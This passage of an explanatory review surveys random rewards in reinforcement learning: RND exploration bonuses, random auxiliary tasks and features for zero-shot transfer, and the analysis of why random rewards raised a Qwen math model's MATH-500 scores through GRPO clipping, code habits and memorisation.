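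### Equal visits, unequal bonuses

Even when the predictor doesn't copy the random network too well, the bonus is a poor measure of how often the agent has visited a state. Suppose each state has its own entry in a table, and each visit removes a tenth of the remaining error. After n visits, the bonus, which is the squared error, is 0.81ⁿ times its initial value. That initial value is random, so a state that starts with an error of 2 will always have 16 times the bonus of an equally visited state that starts with an error of 0.5.

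Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation*, found such differences in a small test and corrected them by adding noise to the target. Each time the agent visits a state s, the target is a fresh draw from a normal distribution with mean μ(s) and variance σ². The best prediction after n visits is the average of the n draws, and its expected squared distance from μ(s) is σ²/n. They use this squared distance as the bonus. The noise helps because it averages out at a known rate, which makes the bonus fall in proportion to 1/n. In their runs on Montezuma's Revenge, this method scored 8,238 and RND scored 5,494.

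Counting screens can also be the wrong goal, because two different situations may look the same. *Exploring through Random Curiosity with General Value Functions* (Ramesh, Kirsch and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a corridor of alternating blue and white tiles that ends in several blue tiles in a row. An agent that sees only the tile under it soon gets no RND bonus for either colour, so it gets none for reaching the unusual ending.

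Their alternative predicts the discounted sum of future random rewards and gives the agent a bonus when its predictors are wrong and disagree with one another. With a discount factor of zero, the prediction error is the same as in RND.

Ramesh and colleagues tested both methods on a lock with 100 columns. In each column, one action out of ten keeps the agent on a good path, and the others send it permanently to a row of dead states. The good actions carry a small penalty, and the only large reward is at the end. After 20 million frames, all ten agents using their method had reached the last column, while the RND agents had reached column 46 on average. An agent's future is easy to predict once it enters the dead row, so a bonus for unpredictable futures rewards staying on the good path.

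### Does RND work because it measures novelty?

The usual explanation of RND assumes that the bonus falls as a state becomes familiar and that the agent learns to maximise the bonus. Mahankali, Hong and Agrawal tested both assumptions in *Does Novelty-Based Exploration Maximize Novelty?* and found problems with each.

They first trained an agent on the RND bonus alone in a grid of about 2,500 states and recorded the bonus in every state during training. In one corner, the bonus was zero in episode 10 but the highest in the grid by episode 20. Similar reversals occurred with a much larger predictor. They then measured the average bonus that a random policy would collect in 13 Atari games at different points in training. A random policy always visits the same distribution of states, so its bonus should fall steadily, but in most of the games it did not.

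The linear example shows one way this can happen. Suppose the target's weights are (0.8, −0.6). At the point (0.6, 0.8) the target outputs zero, so an untrained predictor that also outputs zero makes no error there. After training on (1, 0), the predictor's weights are (0.8, 0), and the squared error at that point rises to 0.23. The same training lowers the expected squared error over all targets from 1 to 0.64. More outputs reduce this effect, but the larger networks had 256 outputs and still showed reversals, so the random draw of the target is probably not the only cause. In a neural network, training on one part of the grid can also change the predictions elsewhere.

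For the second assumption, they compared the trained agent's bonus with a random policy's. In episode 10, the agent collected a bonus of 219 and the random policy 41, but by episode 20 the agent collected 0.6 and the random policy 21.5. Across four training settings and six points in training, the random policy collected more in 19 of 24 comparisons.

This second result is weaker evidence against novelty than it seems. The predictor trains on the states that the agent has just visited, so the bonus has fallen most along the agent's own route. Even an agent that moved from one new place to the next would score badly if the bonus were measured just after each visit. The result does show that the agent is far from maximising the current bonus, so RND's success can't depend on maximising it.

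### Random rewards without novelty

If neither assumption holds very well, the bonus may help just by disturbing the agent's usual behavior. To test this, Mahankali and colleagues replaced the bonus with a random reward that does not measure novelty. An untrained network gave each state s a number Φ(s), and a move from s to s′ earned γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). They re-randomized the network's last layer at regular intervals.

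This formula is known as *potential-based shaping*. Over a whole trajectory the terms cancel in pairs:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀).

The total extra reward depends only on the starting state, so it does not change which policy is best. It can still change what the agent tries while learning, because the agent may receive a reward for a move now and the penalty for it later.

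They tested this and several variants on 13 games in which RND clearly beats PPO, with five runs per game. On their scale, PPO alone scores 0 and RND scores 1. The overall figures leave out the best and worst quarters of the runs:

| Added reward | Overall score |
| --- | --- |
| Random potential, redrawn regularly | 0.73 |
| Random potential, never redrawn | 0.37 |
| Random reward function, redrawn regularly | 0.40 |
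| Random reward function, never redrawn | 0.45 |
| RND bonus turned into a potential | 0.65 |
| Noise reward | −0.15 |

The redrawn potentials recovered 73% of RND's gain and beat RND on seven of the 13 games. The noise reward, which ignores the state, did slightly worse than no bonus. A single fixed random reward function recovered nearly half the gain. Redrawing helped only with the potential formula, but that comparison is not exact because the fixed reward function also had a smaller weight.

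These figures may make random rewards look slightly better than they are. Mahankali and colleagues tuned the random rewards on Venture, one of the 13 games, but took RND's settings from earlier work. They also chose the 13 games because RND outperformed PPO on them. Across 61 games, the random potentials matched or beat PPO in only 34.

On Montezuma's Revenge, the random potentials achieved only 22% of RND's gain over PPO. After 100 million frames, PPO scored about 0, the random potentials 546 and RND 2,496. Mahankali and colleagues suggest that the constantly changing reward stops the agent from remembering promising places, whereas RND's bonus changes smoothly and tends to fade.

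Random Latent Exploration, the 2024 method with the reward φ(s)·z, deals with part of this problem. Its policy receives z, so the agent can learn a different behavior for each z instead of forgetting one to learn the next. Mahankali and colleagues tested it on 57 Atari games, where it had a higher overall score than PPO, RND and a method that adds noise to the network's weights. There, RND was slightly more likely to score below PPO than above it on a randomly chosen game. On nine simulated robotics tasks, Random Latent Exploration roughly matched RND overall.

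Hiding z from the agent lowered its score on Venture, and replacing the rewards with noise made performance considerably worse in the robotics tasks. Varying the number of random features between 2 and 128 made little difference. On Atari, the features came from the agent's own value network followed by a random layer, and a completely random network did slightly worse. So the Atari results depend partly on what the agent had already learned about the game.

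Random Latent Exploration did not improve on PPO in Montezuma's Revenge, even with 200 million frames. Both kinds of random reward failed in this game, which gives a fairly good idea of what novelty adds. To get away from its starting point, an agent only needs to pursue one goal for many steps and then switch to another. Any reward tied to states can make it do this, whether or not the reward measures novelty, and this seems to be enough in most Atari games.

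In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent must cross a long series of familiar rooms to reach each new one. Suppose it can already reach 20 rooms and has found the door to another. If a random reward function gives every room an independent value, the new room has the highest value in only one draw out of 21, and in the rest the agent goes back to a room it knows. With a novelty bonus, the new room always gives the agent the largest reward until the agent has explored it.

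*Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) trains a language model on mathematics problems with an RND bonus computed from the model's internal signals. RND was especially effective, but other novelty bonuses also consistently improved on the same training without a bonus. This suggests that having a novelty bonus matters more than exactly how it measures novelty, though the results don't rule out that a random reward would also have helped.

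Another possible explanation for the Atari results is that RND's bonus fades during training, while the random rewards do not. Testing random rewards that gradually shrink would distinguish between the two explanations. If these rewards still failed on Montezuma's Revenge, the reason would almost certainly be that they lack a record of where the agent has already been.

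## Do agents trained on random rewards do better on real tasks?

Agents trained on random rewards can often apply what they learned to a real task later. They learn where their actions lead, but this knowledge helps only if the real reward resembles the random ones and the training data include the behaviour that the task needs.

### Random questions about the future

In the simplest kind of practice, the agent pursues the real reward and also learns to predict random quantities. Zheng, Veeriah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning State Representations from Random Deep Action-conditional Predictions*, wrote a program that generates such prediction questions. For Atari games it works as follows:

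1. Divide the screen into 16 square patches and apply the same random weighted sum to the pixels of each. A patch's signal is the size of the change in this sum from one frame to the next.
2. For each patch, ask for the discounted total of its future signals if the agent keeps following its current policy.
3. Add eight more layers of questions. Each new question names an action for the agent to take now. The answer is the next signal from a randomly chosen patch, plus the next step's answer to a randomly chosen question from the layer below.

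The answer to a second-layer question might be the signal from patch 3 after the agent moves left, plus the signal from patch 7 after it then fires, plus all later signals from patch 12. A game with four actions has 528 questions, which stay the same throughout training.

A small example shows why the questions include actions. Zheng and colleagues put a randomly moving agent in an empty room of seven by seven cells, with a reward for reaching one cell in the top row. They trained a network's features to predict how often the agent would bump into a wall, then found that those features could not represent the value of each cell. Because the room is symmetric, all four corners have the same expected number of bumps, but they are at different distances from the reward.

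Questions about particular actions break the symmetry. An agent in the leftmost column bumps into the wall on its first move left, one in the next column on its second, and one in the third column on its third. The same holds on the right, and only an agent in the middle column hits neither wall within three moves. Three moves therefore identify every column and, by the same argument, every row. In the experiment, questions about sequences of three actions reduced the error to that of a network trained directly on the reward. When 64 random signals replaced the bumps, random questions eventually did as well as the hand-picked ones.

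Zheng and colleagues then tested the method on 49 Atari games and on 12 tasks from DeepMind Lab, a set of three-dimensional environments. Their baseline was A2C, a standard algorithm that learns a policy and a value function together. In one version, they trained the shared features only on the random questions and used the game score to train only the layers that turned those features into actions and values. This agent beat ordinary A2C on Atari and matched its final performance on DeepMind Lab.

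When agents learned their features from both the score and the random questions, they matched or beat agents that used any of three auxiliary tasks designed by people in place of the questions. Those tasks were predicting the real reward at ten discount factors, learning to change patches of the screen, and (tested only on Atari) learning to match altered copies of the same frames.

In the first version, the score still influenced the features indirectly because it was used to train the policy, which determined the screens the agent saw and the futures it had to predict. The random questions also rely partly on human design, since their signal is similar to the one used in the task of changing patches of the screen.

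### Learning to maximise random rewards

Random rewards did less well in a study where the agent had to learn the best possible value of each one. In *The Value-Improvement Path*, Dabney, Barreto and colleagues (2020) trained agents on 57 Atari games and had them learn extra value functions from shared features. One set of extra rewards came from an untrained network f. A move from screen x to screen x′ earned tanh(100[f(x′) − f(x)]), which lies between −1 and 1.

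In the long run, these random rewards helped less than the other auxiliary tasks in the study. Dabney and colleagues explain that an agent's features need to fit the value functions of the policies it passes through as it improves. The best policy for a random reward may be one the agent never comes close to, and a network of limited size loses accuracy elsewhere if it has to represent that policy's values too. The best auxiliary tasks in the study used the agent's own earlier policies or value estimates, and an agent with such a task roughly doubled the baseline's mean and median scores.

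But in some games where exploration is especially hard, the random rewards worked best. Dabney and colleagues suggest that random rewards are most useful when real rewards are sparse. This fits Lyle and Rowland's finding that random rewards keep features from shrinking to zero before the agent finds a real reward.

Most of Zheng and colleagues' questions are about the agent's current policy after a few chosen actions, so they are more closely related to the values the agent needs. This may be why they did better. But the two studies used different learning algorithms and comparison tasks, so their results don't establish this.

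Another option is to make the targets independent of the agent's current behavior. *Proto-Value Networks* (2023) uses untrained networks to define random sets of states. For each set, the reward is 1 in states inside it and 0 elsewhere, and the agent learns features that predict the value of each reward under a policy that acts at random. A reward for one exact screen would almost never occur in a video game, but a set can include many screens. Because the policy never changes, the agent can learn these values from any stored data with good enough coverage.

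The targets then depend only on the environment as a randomly acting agent experiences it. In Montezuma's Revenge, random play hardly ever leaves the first room, so the values of most positions in that room would contain almost no information about the rooms beyond it.

### Building a new reward out of random ones

So far, the random rewards have only helped to shape a network's features. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Supervised Reinforcement Learning that Transfers using Random Features*, used them to choose actions as well. Their method, RaMP, starts from recordings of a robot's movements without any rewards:

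1. Create 2,048 small untrained networks. Each turns a state and an action into one number, φₖ(s, a).
2. Train a second set of networks to predict the discounted total of each number over the next 10 or 16 steps, given the current state and the sequence of actions the robot will take.
3. When a new task arrives, let the robot act at random for 2,500 steps and record its rewards. Find the weights wₖ for which the sum of wₖφₖ best fits those rewards.
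4. Generate 1,024 random action sequences, and use the same weights to add up the predicted totals for each. Carry out the first action of the best sequence, then repeat this step.

The corridor with cells A, B and C shows why the weights can be reused. Suppose there are two random features, φ₁ and φ₂, and a new reward that equals 2φ₁ − 3φ₂:

| | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| φ₁ | 1 | 0 | 2 |
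| φ₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| New reward | 2 | −3 | 1 |

An agent in B is deciding whether to go to A or C, where it will stay for a second step. With γ = 0.9, a cell's number counts once for the first step and 0.9 times for the second, so 1.9 times in all. Going to A gives totals of 1.9 for φ₁ and 0 for φ₂, and going to C gives 3.8 and 1.9. The agent can learn these four totals before it knows the task.

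It then finds out that A pays 2 and B pays −3, which is enough to work out the weights 2 and −3. Going left is worth 2 × 1.9 = 3.8, and going right is worth 2 × 3.8 − 3 × 1.9 = 1.9. So the agent goes left, and it has also correctly predicted a reward of 1 in C without having seen it. In general,

Σₜ γᵗr(sₜ, aₜ) = Σₜ γᵗ Σₖ wₖφₖ(sₜ, aₜ) = Σₖ wₖ [Σₜ γᵗφₖ(sₜ, aₜ)],

because we can add up the terms in either order. If the environment is random, the same holds for expected totals.

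No single successor matrix gives the optimal values for every reward. RaMP avoids this problem by predicting totals for action sequences instead of for one policy. Each sequence's value is linear in the reward, and the agent picks the sequence with the largest value only after applying the weights.

### When the new reward does not fit

The *span* of a set of features is the set of all rewards that a weighted sum of them can produce. In the corridor, any such reward gives C twice the reward of A plus the reward of B. A reward of 1 in A and 0 elsewhere breaks this rule, so no weights can produce it.

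The weights with the smallest squared error are 1/3 and −1/3, which give fitted rewards of 1/3 in A, −1/3 in B and 1/3 in C. The agent now rates both plans at 0.63 and has no reason to choose A, even though it predicts both features perfectly. A third feature that is not a combination of the first two would solve this, because three independent features can produce any reward on three cells.

A robot has infinitely many possible states, so no finite set of features covers every reward. Chen and colleagues proved that, with enough data and enough random features, the error in the predicted value of any policy is at most about

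√(E/ρ)/(1 − γ),

where E is the smallest mean squared error with which features of this kind can fit the reward, and ρ is the probability of the rarest combination of state and action in the data. Suppose this probability is one in a million and γ = 0.9. A typical fitting error of 0.001 would then still allow an error of 10 in the value. If some combination never appears in the data, there is no guarantee at all.

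In simulations, RaMP adapted to new rewards faster than the other methods on four tasks with a robot arm: reaching across a wall, opening a door, turning on a tap and pressing a button. It also predicted long-run rewards more accurately than a model that predicts one step at a time, because such a model feeds each prediction into the next, so its errors build up. On a double pendulum, whose movements are chaotic, RaMP's error was 65 and the one-step model's was 395.

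The type of random features mattered more than their number. On the reaching task, features from untrained networks led to an average return of 821, compared with 189 for purely linear random features and 163 for hand-chosen polynomials. As the number of network features varied from 128 to 4,096, the return stayed between 765 and 855, a range within the variation between runs. Much of the benefit therefore came from the networks' inductive bias.

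RaMP had mixed results when it received camera images instead of a list of positions. It roughly matched Dreamer, a method that learns a model of the environment, at reaching and at turning on the tap, but did much worse at opening the door. Chen and colleagues suggest that random features respond to changes in the image, while the objects that matter may take up only a few pixels.

The training data were also less neutral than the rewards. Chen and colleagues tested a one-legged hopping robot on standing, jumping, running backwards and sprinting. They had collected the data with 50 noisy policies, 40 of which came from agents trained on those four tasks. The recordings contained no rewards for the tasks, but they did contain the relevant movements. The competing methods learned from the same recordings, so the comparison is still informative, but it does not show that RaMP would have worked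 with data from a robot that had never jumped.

### Random features against learned ones

RaMP has to search through action sequences at every step. In the stricter setting of *zero-shot reinforcement learning*, the agent trains without knowing its future tasks, and must then act well on a new reward function without further training or planning.

Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2023), in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, tested several ways of training an agent before the real reward is known. Most train a policy on rewards that are random weighted sums of features, φ(s)·z, and give it the weights z as an input, as in Random Latent Exploration. Once the real reward is known, they find the z that fits it best and follow the policy for that z. If training is perfect, this policy is optimal for any reward that is a weighted sum of the features.

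Touati and colleagues kept most of this procedure but changed the features. One version used the outputs of an untrained network. Another used *Laplacian* features, which are trained to be similar for consecutive states but to differ across the data as a whole, and so approximate the slow patterns of the environment's dynamics. A third method, *forward-backward representations*, learns its features together with a compressed model of the states that each policy will visit.

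The table gives average scores after training on data from an agent that explored with random network distillation. In the maze, the agent had to reach 20 different goals. The other three environments each had four tasks, such as walking, running or jumping.

| Environment | Random features | Laplacian features | Forward-backward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maze | 9 | 707 | 710 |
| Two-legged walker | 258 | 613 | 654 |
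| Cheetah | 230 | 242 | 513 |
| Four-legged robot | 685 | 505 | 606 |

Across all tasks and datasets, forward-backward representations reached 81% of the performance of an agent trained on the same data with the real rewards, and Laplacian features 74%. Random features almost completely failed in the maze but beat both methods on the four-legged robot.

The failure in the maze probably has two causes. An untrained network's outputs tend to vary smoothly with position, so many of them are nearly redundant. Touati and colleagues found that only 38% of the independent directions in the random features varied noticeably in the maze, compared with all of them in the other environments. An untrained network also gives similar features to two points on opposite sides of a thin wall, because their coordinates are similar. A reward for reaching one point then also gives some reward at the other, although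 the route between them may be long. Laplacian features can distinguish the two points because they are learned from the agent's movements.

Well-chosen features can work even for a reward outside their span. Touati and colleagues give the example of n states in a ring, where the agent can move left or right. Two features are enough to reach any goal g, namely cos(2πs/n) and sin(2πs/n). The best fit to a reward of 1 at g and 0 elsewhere is

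(2/n) cos(2π(s − g)/n).

The fitted reward is a poor copy of the original, since it is positive over about half the ring. But it peaks at g and falls steadily on both sides, so an agent that follows it will reach the goal by the shortest route. In the corridor, by contrast, the fitted reward was equally high in A and C, so it did not identify the goal. A large fitting error therefore does no harm if the fitted reward still leads to the right behaviour.

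Random features worked for Chen and colleagues on the robot arm but failed in this maze. Their method, RaMP, used 2,048 features, while Touati and colleagues used 100, and RaMP could also plan. The number of features may not be the main reason for the difference, since RaMP did fairly well on the reaching task with only 128. Nobody has tested both methods on the same tasks with the same features, so it is unclear how much the planning contributed.

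In all these versions, the agent practised on random combinations of features. The learned features did better because the random rewards built from them had a structure that followed the environment's dynamics. The results therefore count against one way of drawing random rewards, but not against practising on random rewards in general.

The data limited every method. On one of the three datasets, even the agent trained with the real rewards did badly with the four-legged robot. On the standing task, random features scored 413 on this dataset and 966 on another, while forward-backward representations scored 287 and 924.

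### Mixing several kinds of random reward

A new task can be described to an agent with examples of its reward instead of a weighted sum of fixed features. In *Unsupervised Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Functional Reward Encodings*, Frans, Park and colleagues (2024) trained an encoder that takes 32 states with their rewards and summarises the reward function as a short list of numbers, z. A second network is trained to predict the rewards of other states from z. Once both are trained, a policy that also receives z learns to maximise many random rewards. For a real task, the agent needs 32 examples of the reward and no further training.

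By the no-free-lunch theorem, this cannot work if each state has an independent random reward. Frans and colleagues therefore used an equal mixture of three more orderly kinds of random reward:

- *Goal rewards* cost the agent 1 at every step until it reaches a randomly chosen state from the data.
- *Linear rewards* are random weighted sums of the numbers that describe the state, with most of the weights set to zero.
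- *Network rewards* are the outputs of small untrained networks.

On a scale from 0 to 100, the method averaged 57 across tests in a maze with a four-legged robot, on the walker and cheetah, and in a simulated kitchen. Forward-backward representations averaged 24 and successor features averaged 18, even though both received 5,120 examples of each reward and the method received only 32. The largest difference was in the kitchen, where the method scored 66, forward-backward representations scored 3, and successor features scored 1.

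Forward-backward representations did better than the agent trained on a mixture of random rewards at making the robots move at a required speed, scoring 64 against 34 on the walker and 51 against 20 on the cheetah. An agent trained only to reach goals scored 100 on the cheetah's goal-reaching tasks, compared with 58 for the agent trained on the mixture.

Frans and colleagues then changed the mixture in the maze while keeping the total amount of training the same. The last task column but one contains rewards from a procedural noise generator:

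| Training rewards | Reaching goals | Moving in a set direction | Noise rewards | Following set paths | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three | 48.8 | 55.2 | 21.3 | 63.8 | 47.3 |
| Goals only | 66.0 | 6.6 | 23.5 | 8.3 | 26.1 |
| Linear only | 6.0 | 55.5 | 14.4 | 50.5 | 31.6 |
| Networks only | 24.0 | −6.6 | 18.5 | 65.4 | 25.3 |
| Goals and linear | 54.0 | 67.1 | 10.7 | 55.8 | 46.9 |

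All these agents had the same maze, recordings and learning algorithm. The agent trained only on goals reached goals well but could hardly move in a set direction, and the agent trained only on linear rewards had the opposite problem. Each learned only as much about the dynamics as its own kind of reward required.

The table only partly supports Frans and colleagues' conclusion that performance grows with the diversity of the random rewards. Adding network rewards to goals and linear rewards raised the average by 0.4 points, well within the variation between runs. Scores rose for noise rewards and set paths but fell for goals and directions, perhaps because the agent had less time to practise them. Most of the mixture's advantage came from including both goals and linear rewards, which closely resemble two of the four groups of test tasks.

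This makes it hard to call the mixture uninformed. The designers didn't tell the agent which goal or direction it would later receive, but they included rewards for reaching a place and for moving in a direction, which are both things people often ask robots to do. On the walker and cheetah, they also gave the encoder measurements such as speed or torso height, because the real rewards depended on them. They call their choice of mixture "somewhat ad hoc" and leave open whether a better general one exists.

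### Which distribution should an agent practise on?

Later work has clarified this question more than answered it. In *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025) use the term *pseudo reward-free* for training on random rewards that carry no information about the later tasks. They argue that such training generalises only as well as the chosen reward distribution covers those tasks. They also note that different reward functions can lead to the same behaviour. For example, adding 1 to the reward of every state changes all the values but not the best policy. Two very different reward distributions can therefore train an agent on much the same skills.

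Ollivier found that the same features were best for three different distributions of random rewards, which gives some support to this. The finding may not conflict with the large differences between the mixtures of Frans and colleagues, because it covers only small improvements on a fixed policy, whereas an agent in the maze has to learn a whole new behaviour for each reward. All three of Ollivier's distributions also treat states individually, while a linear reward connects the rewards of states all over the maze.

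Even an agent with a suitable range of skills has to find out which one the task needs. Most zero-shot methods assume that someone provides a set of states with their rewards, which is impossible if the reward comes from, for example, a person's reactions to what the agent does. In *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*, Bagot, Lefort and Matignon (2026) let the agent discover the weights by trying out its skills. At each step, the agent estimates the weights from the rewards so far, then picks a skill that it expects either to earn a high reward or to visit states whose features would make the estimate more certain.

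In the corridor with two features, an agent that has seen the reward in A knows the first weight. Visiting A again would add nothing, but visiting either B or C would reveal the second weight. The agent also does not need to explore differences that its features ignore, which could make its search much faster than random movement. Bagot and colleagues tested the method in a nine-by-nine grid and found that the agent balanced exploration with collecting rewards. The method assumes that the real reward is a weighted sum of the features, plus noise. If that assumption is wrong, further exploration will improve the agent's estimate of the best-fitting weights, but those weights may still lead to the wrong behaviour.

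## Why did random rewards raise a language model's mathematics scores?

Random rewards raised one language model's mathematics scores almost as much as correct rewards did. Since random rewards carry no information about which answers are correct, the improvement must have come from the model, the training algorithm or the test.

### The experiment

In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a model writes a response to a question, and a program gives a reward of 1 if the final answer matches the answer key and 0 if it doesn't. Shao and colleagues kept this procedure but changed the rule for giving rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, which began by solving 49.4% of the 500 problems in MATH-500. After 300 training steps its score had changed as follows:

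| The model gets a reward of 1 for | Change in points |
| --- | --- |
| The correct answer | +29.1 |
| The answer it gave most often before training | +27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | +24.1 |
| Heads on a coin flip | +21.4 |
| Any answer inside a box | +13.8 |

*Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, an earlier account on Interconnects by one of the co-authors, reported gains of 15.8 points for random rewards and 24.6 for correct ones, so the exact figures depend on the set-up or the run.

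Random rewards barely helped Llama and OLMo models, and made some of them worse. They also helped Qwen less on newer questions. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, random rewards raised Qwen's score by 10.2 points and correct rewards raised it by 15.3. On the 2025 AIME, which is more recent than the training data of every model in the study, correct rewards clearly did better than the other rewards, which changed Qwen's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

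### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

Shao and colleagues used *group relative policy optimization*, or GRPO, which works as follows:

1. The model writes a group of responses to the same question (16 in this experiment).
2. Each response i receives a reward rᵢ.
3. The algorithm computes the response's *advantage*, Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean)/(standard deviation), using the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If all the rewards are equal, every advantage is zero.
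4. Gradient descent makes the tokens in responses with positive advantages more likely, and those in responses with negative advantages less likely.

Suppose a group has four responses and only one is correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct response has an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others has an advantage of −0.58. The model therefore becomes more likely to write the correct response.

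With coin flips, the advantages in a group still add up to zero, but they no longer depend on what the responses contain. Every response therefore has an expected advantage of zero. Let g be the change in the weights that would make a response more likely. The expected update is

E[A·g] = E[A]·E[g] = 0.

Each update still moves the weights, but in no consistent direction. This is true even if most of the model's responses are correct, because then most of the responses with negative advantages are correct too.

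### How clipping can favour likely outputs

GRPO usually makes several updates from the same batch of responses. After the first update, the model's probability for a token differs from the probability it had when it wrote the response. Let ρ be the new probability divided by the old one. To keep the model from changing too much at once, GRPO maximises

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A),

where the clip function replaces any ρ outside the two limits with the nearest limit. With ε = 0.2, as in this experiment, the algorithm stops raising a token's probability once it exceeds 1.2 times its old value, and stops lowering it once it falls below 0.8 times that value.

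With a noise reward, the upward and downward pushes cancel between these limits. Above the upper limit only downward pushes remain, and below the lower limit only upward ones. Shao and colleagues derived the expected update for a token:

- μ∇ρ if ρ < 0.8
- 0 if ρ is between 0.8 and 1.2
- −μ∇ρ if ρ > 1.2

Here ∇ρ is the direction of weight change that makes the token more likely, and μ is half the average size of the advantages. The derivation treats ρ as independent of the coin flips, which is only approximately true after the first update.

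Clipping pulls probabilities back towards their old values, but it affects likely and unlikely tokens differently because no probability can exceed 1. The upper limit here is 1.2 times the old probability. A token with a probability of 0.85 would have to reach 1.02 to cross its limit, so clipping can only push it up. A token with a probability of 0.02 crosses its limit at 0.024, so even a tiny rise can lead to a push back down. Over many batches, this could make a model write more of what it already tended to write.

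Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found the same tendency in a problem that doesn't involve language. An agent chooses between two options that have the same average reward. Under GRPO, the agent drifted towards whichever option it had been more likely to choose at the start, but under an older algorithm without clipping it did not.

### A habit of writing code

Strengthening a model's habits raises its score only if those habits help it answer correctly. Before training, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses contained Python code. The model could not run this code, so it predicted the output. It answered 60.9% of questions correctly when it wrote code and 28.0% when it didn't. During training on random rewards, the share of responses with code gradually rose to as much as 95.6%. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, this shift would have raised the overall score from 49.4% to 59.5%,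 about half of the actual gain.

Shao and colleagues also made models begin every response with a statement that they would use Python. This raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 15 points without any training, but lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's from 36.8% to 15.2%. One OLMo model already wrote code in 98% of its responses. Strengthening that habit would not help it, because its responses with code were right only 21% of the time, compared with 40% for those without.

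But code explains only part of the gain. When Shao and colleagues rewarded wrong answers only if the response contained no Python, MATH-500 scores rose as much as before. They suggest that training may also strengthen other useful habits, such as not repeating text.

To test the role of clipping, researchers removed it in three ways and trained on random rewards for up to 650 steps. Neither accuracy nor the use of code rose consistently. But runs without clipping varied a lot, and some improved by chance.

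### Had the model already seen the test?

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that Qwen's original training data included the MATH-500 problems. They gave models the first 60% of each problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. It also answered 53.6% of these incomplete problems correctly. One problem asked how many integers n met a condition that had been cut off. A related Qwen model correctly supplied the condition, that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and gave the right answer, 7. On LiveMathBench, a newer test, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed none of the problems and answered only 2% correctly.

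Wu and colleagues then generated RandomCalculation, a set of arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Each problem combined random whole numbers, fractions, squares and cubes. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems with five steps of calculation, and separately on 700 with ten steps. Performance improved steadily with correct rewards, showed no reliable gain with random rewards, and collapsed rapidly with inverted rewards.

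This makes it unlikely that random rewards improve mathematical ability in general, but it is weaker evidence that memory explains the gain on MATH-500. RandomCalculation is new, but it also tests a different kind of problem from MATH-500, and a habit that helps set up a word problem may be useless for a long sum.

Memory alone also doesn't explain why random rewards would make the model produce memorised answers. Wu and colleagues explain this with clipping. A memorised answer consists of likely tokens, and clipping can raise their probability further. In ten-step calculations, a typical token had a probability of about 0.5, so its clipping limits were 0.4 and 0.6, and the random updates rarely crossed either. Memory and clipping could therefore be parts of the same explanation.

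In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for this memory inside the network. They studied questions that Qwen2.5-Math-7B got wrong before training on such rewards and right afterwards. Restoring the original weights in part of layers 18 to 20 lowered the trained model's accuracy on those questions in MATH-500 from 98% to 86%. The same change made no difference on LiveMathBench. However, the original model scored 78% when retested on the MATH-500 questions it had got wrong, so some of those failures were probably due to chance.

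They also built a detector for signs of memorised answers. It flagged 79 of 128 newly solved MATH-500 questions, but none of 130 questions from LiveMathBench and the 2025 AIME. Weakening the relevant units whenever the detector fired undid only 19 of the 128 successes (15%). This is good evidence that memory contributed, and it may account for a larger share, since weakening a few units may not block every route to a memorised answer.

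Another of their tests used a model trained on rewards for wrong answers, so it applies less directly to coin-flip rewards. On MATH-500, the probability that model gave to the correct answers rose during training, while the probability it gave to the full text of questions and answers fell. In Llama, both probabilities fell.

### Is clipping strong enough?

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that clipping happens too rarely to explain the gain. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. They also calculated that the unclipped part of the training signal was on average at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

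The bias could still matter despite being smaller, because it is consistent and accumulates, while the unclipped part has a random sign and mostly cancels out. Over n independent responses, random pushes of size 17 add up to about 17√n, and a constant push of size 1 adds up to n. The constant push would catch up after 17² = 289 responses, and each training batch contained 2,048. But the real bias may be much smaller than the paper's upper limit.

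Their experiments are a more serious challenge, because runs without clipping often improved and runs with clipping sometimes got worse, the opposite of what Shao and colleagues had found. Oertell and colleagues trained the same kind of model with GRPO and random rewards, and its accuracy rose considerably in one run and fell in another. Two algorithms designed to follow the true gradient, without clipping or similar shortcuts, left its accuracy roughly unchanged. Results vary so much between runs that a handful of runs can easily be misleading.

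Chen and colleagues propose that the effect of random rewards depends on how strong the model already is. Suppose n of the G responses in a group are correct. Before division by the standard deviation, correct rewards would give those n responses a total advantage of n(G − n)/G. Random rewards reduce this total to zero on average, and the reduction has a variance of n(G − n)/(4G). With 16 responses, the average reduction is 4 if eight are correct and 1.75 if fourteen are, and the variance falls from 1 to 0.44. A strong model's training should therefore be steadier.

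But the average loss exactly equals the advantage that correct rewards would have given, so the average net gain is zero. The calculation explains why a strong model's score fluctuates less, but not why it rises.

The link with model strength is better supported than this explanation of it. A Llama model trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model improved from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 in 100 steps of random rewards without clipping, before its training became unstable. It also improved with clipping, so the effect is not confined to Qwen models. A smaller Qwen mathematics model did not make similar gains. Chen and colleagues say contamination does not explain the effect, but they also report signs that both the Llama model's base and its teacher had been exposed to MATH-500.

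### How low was the starting score?

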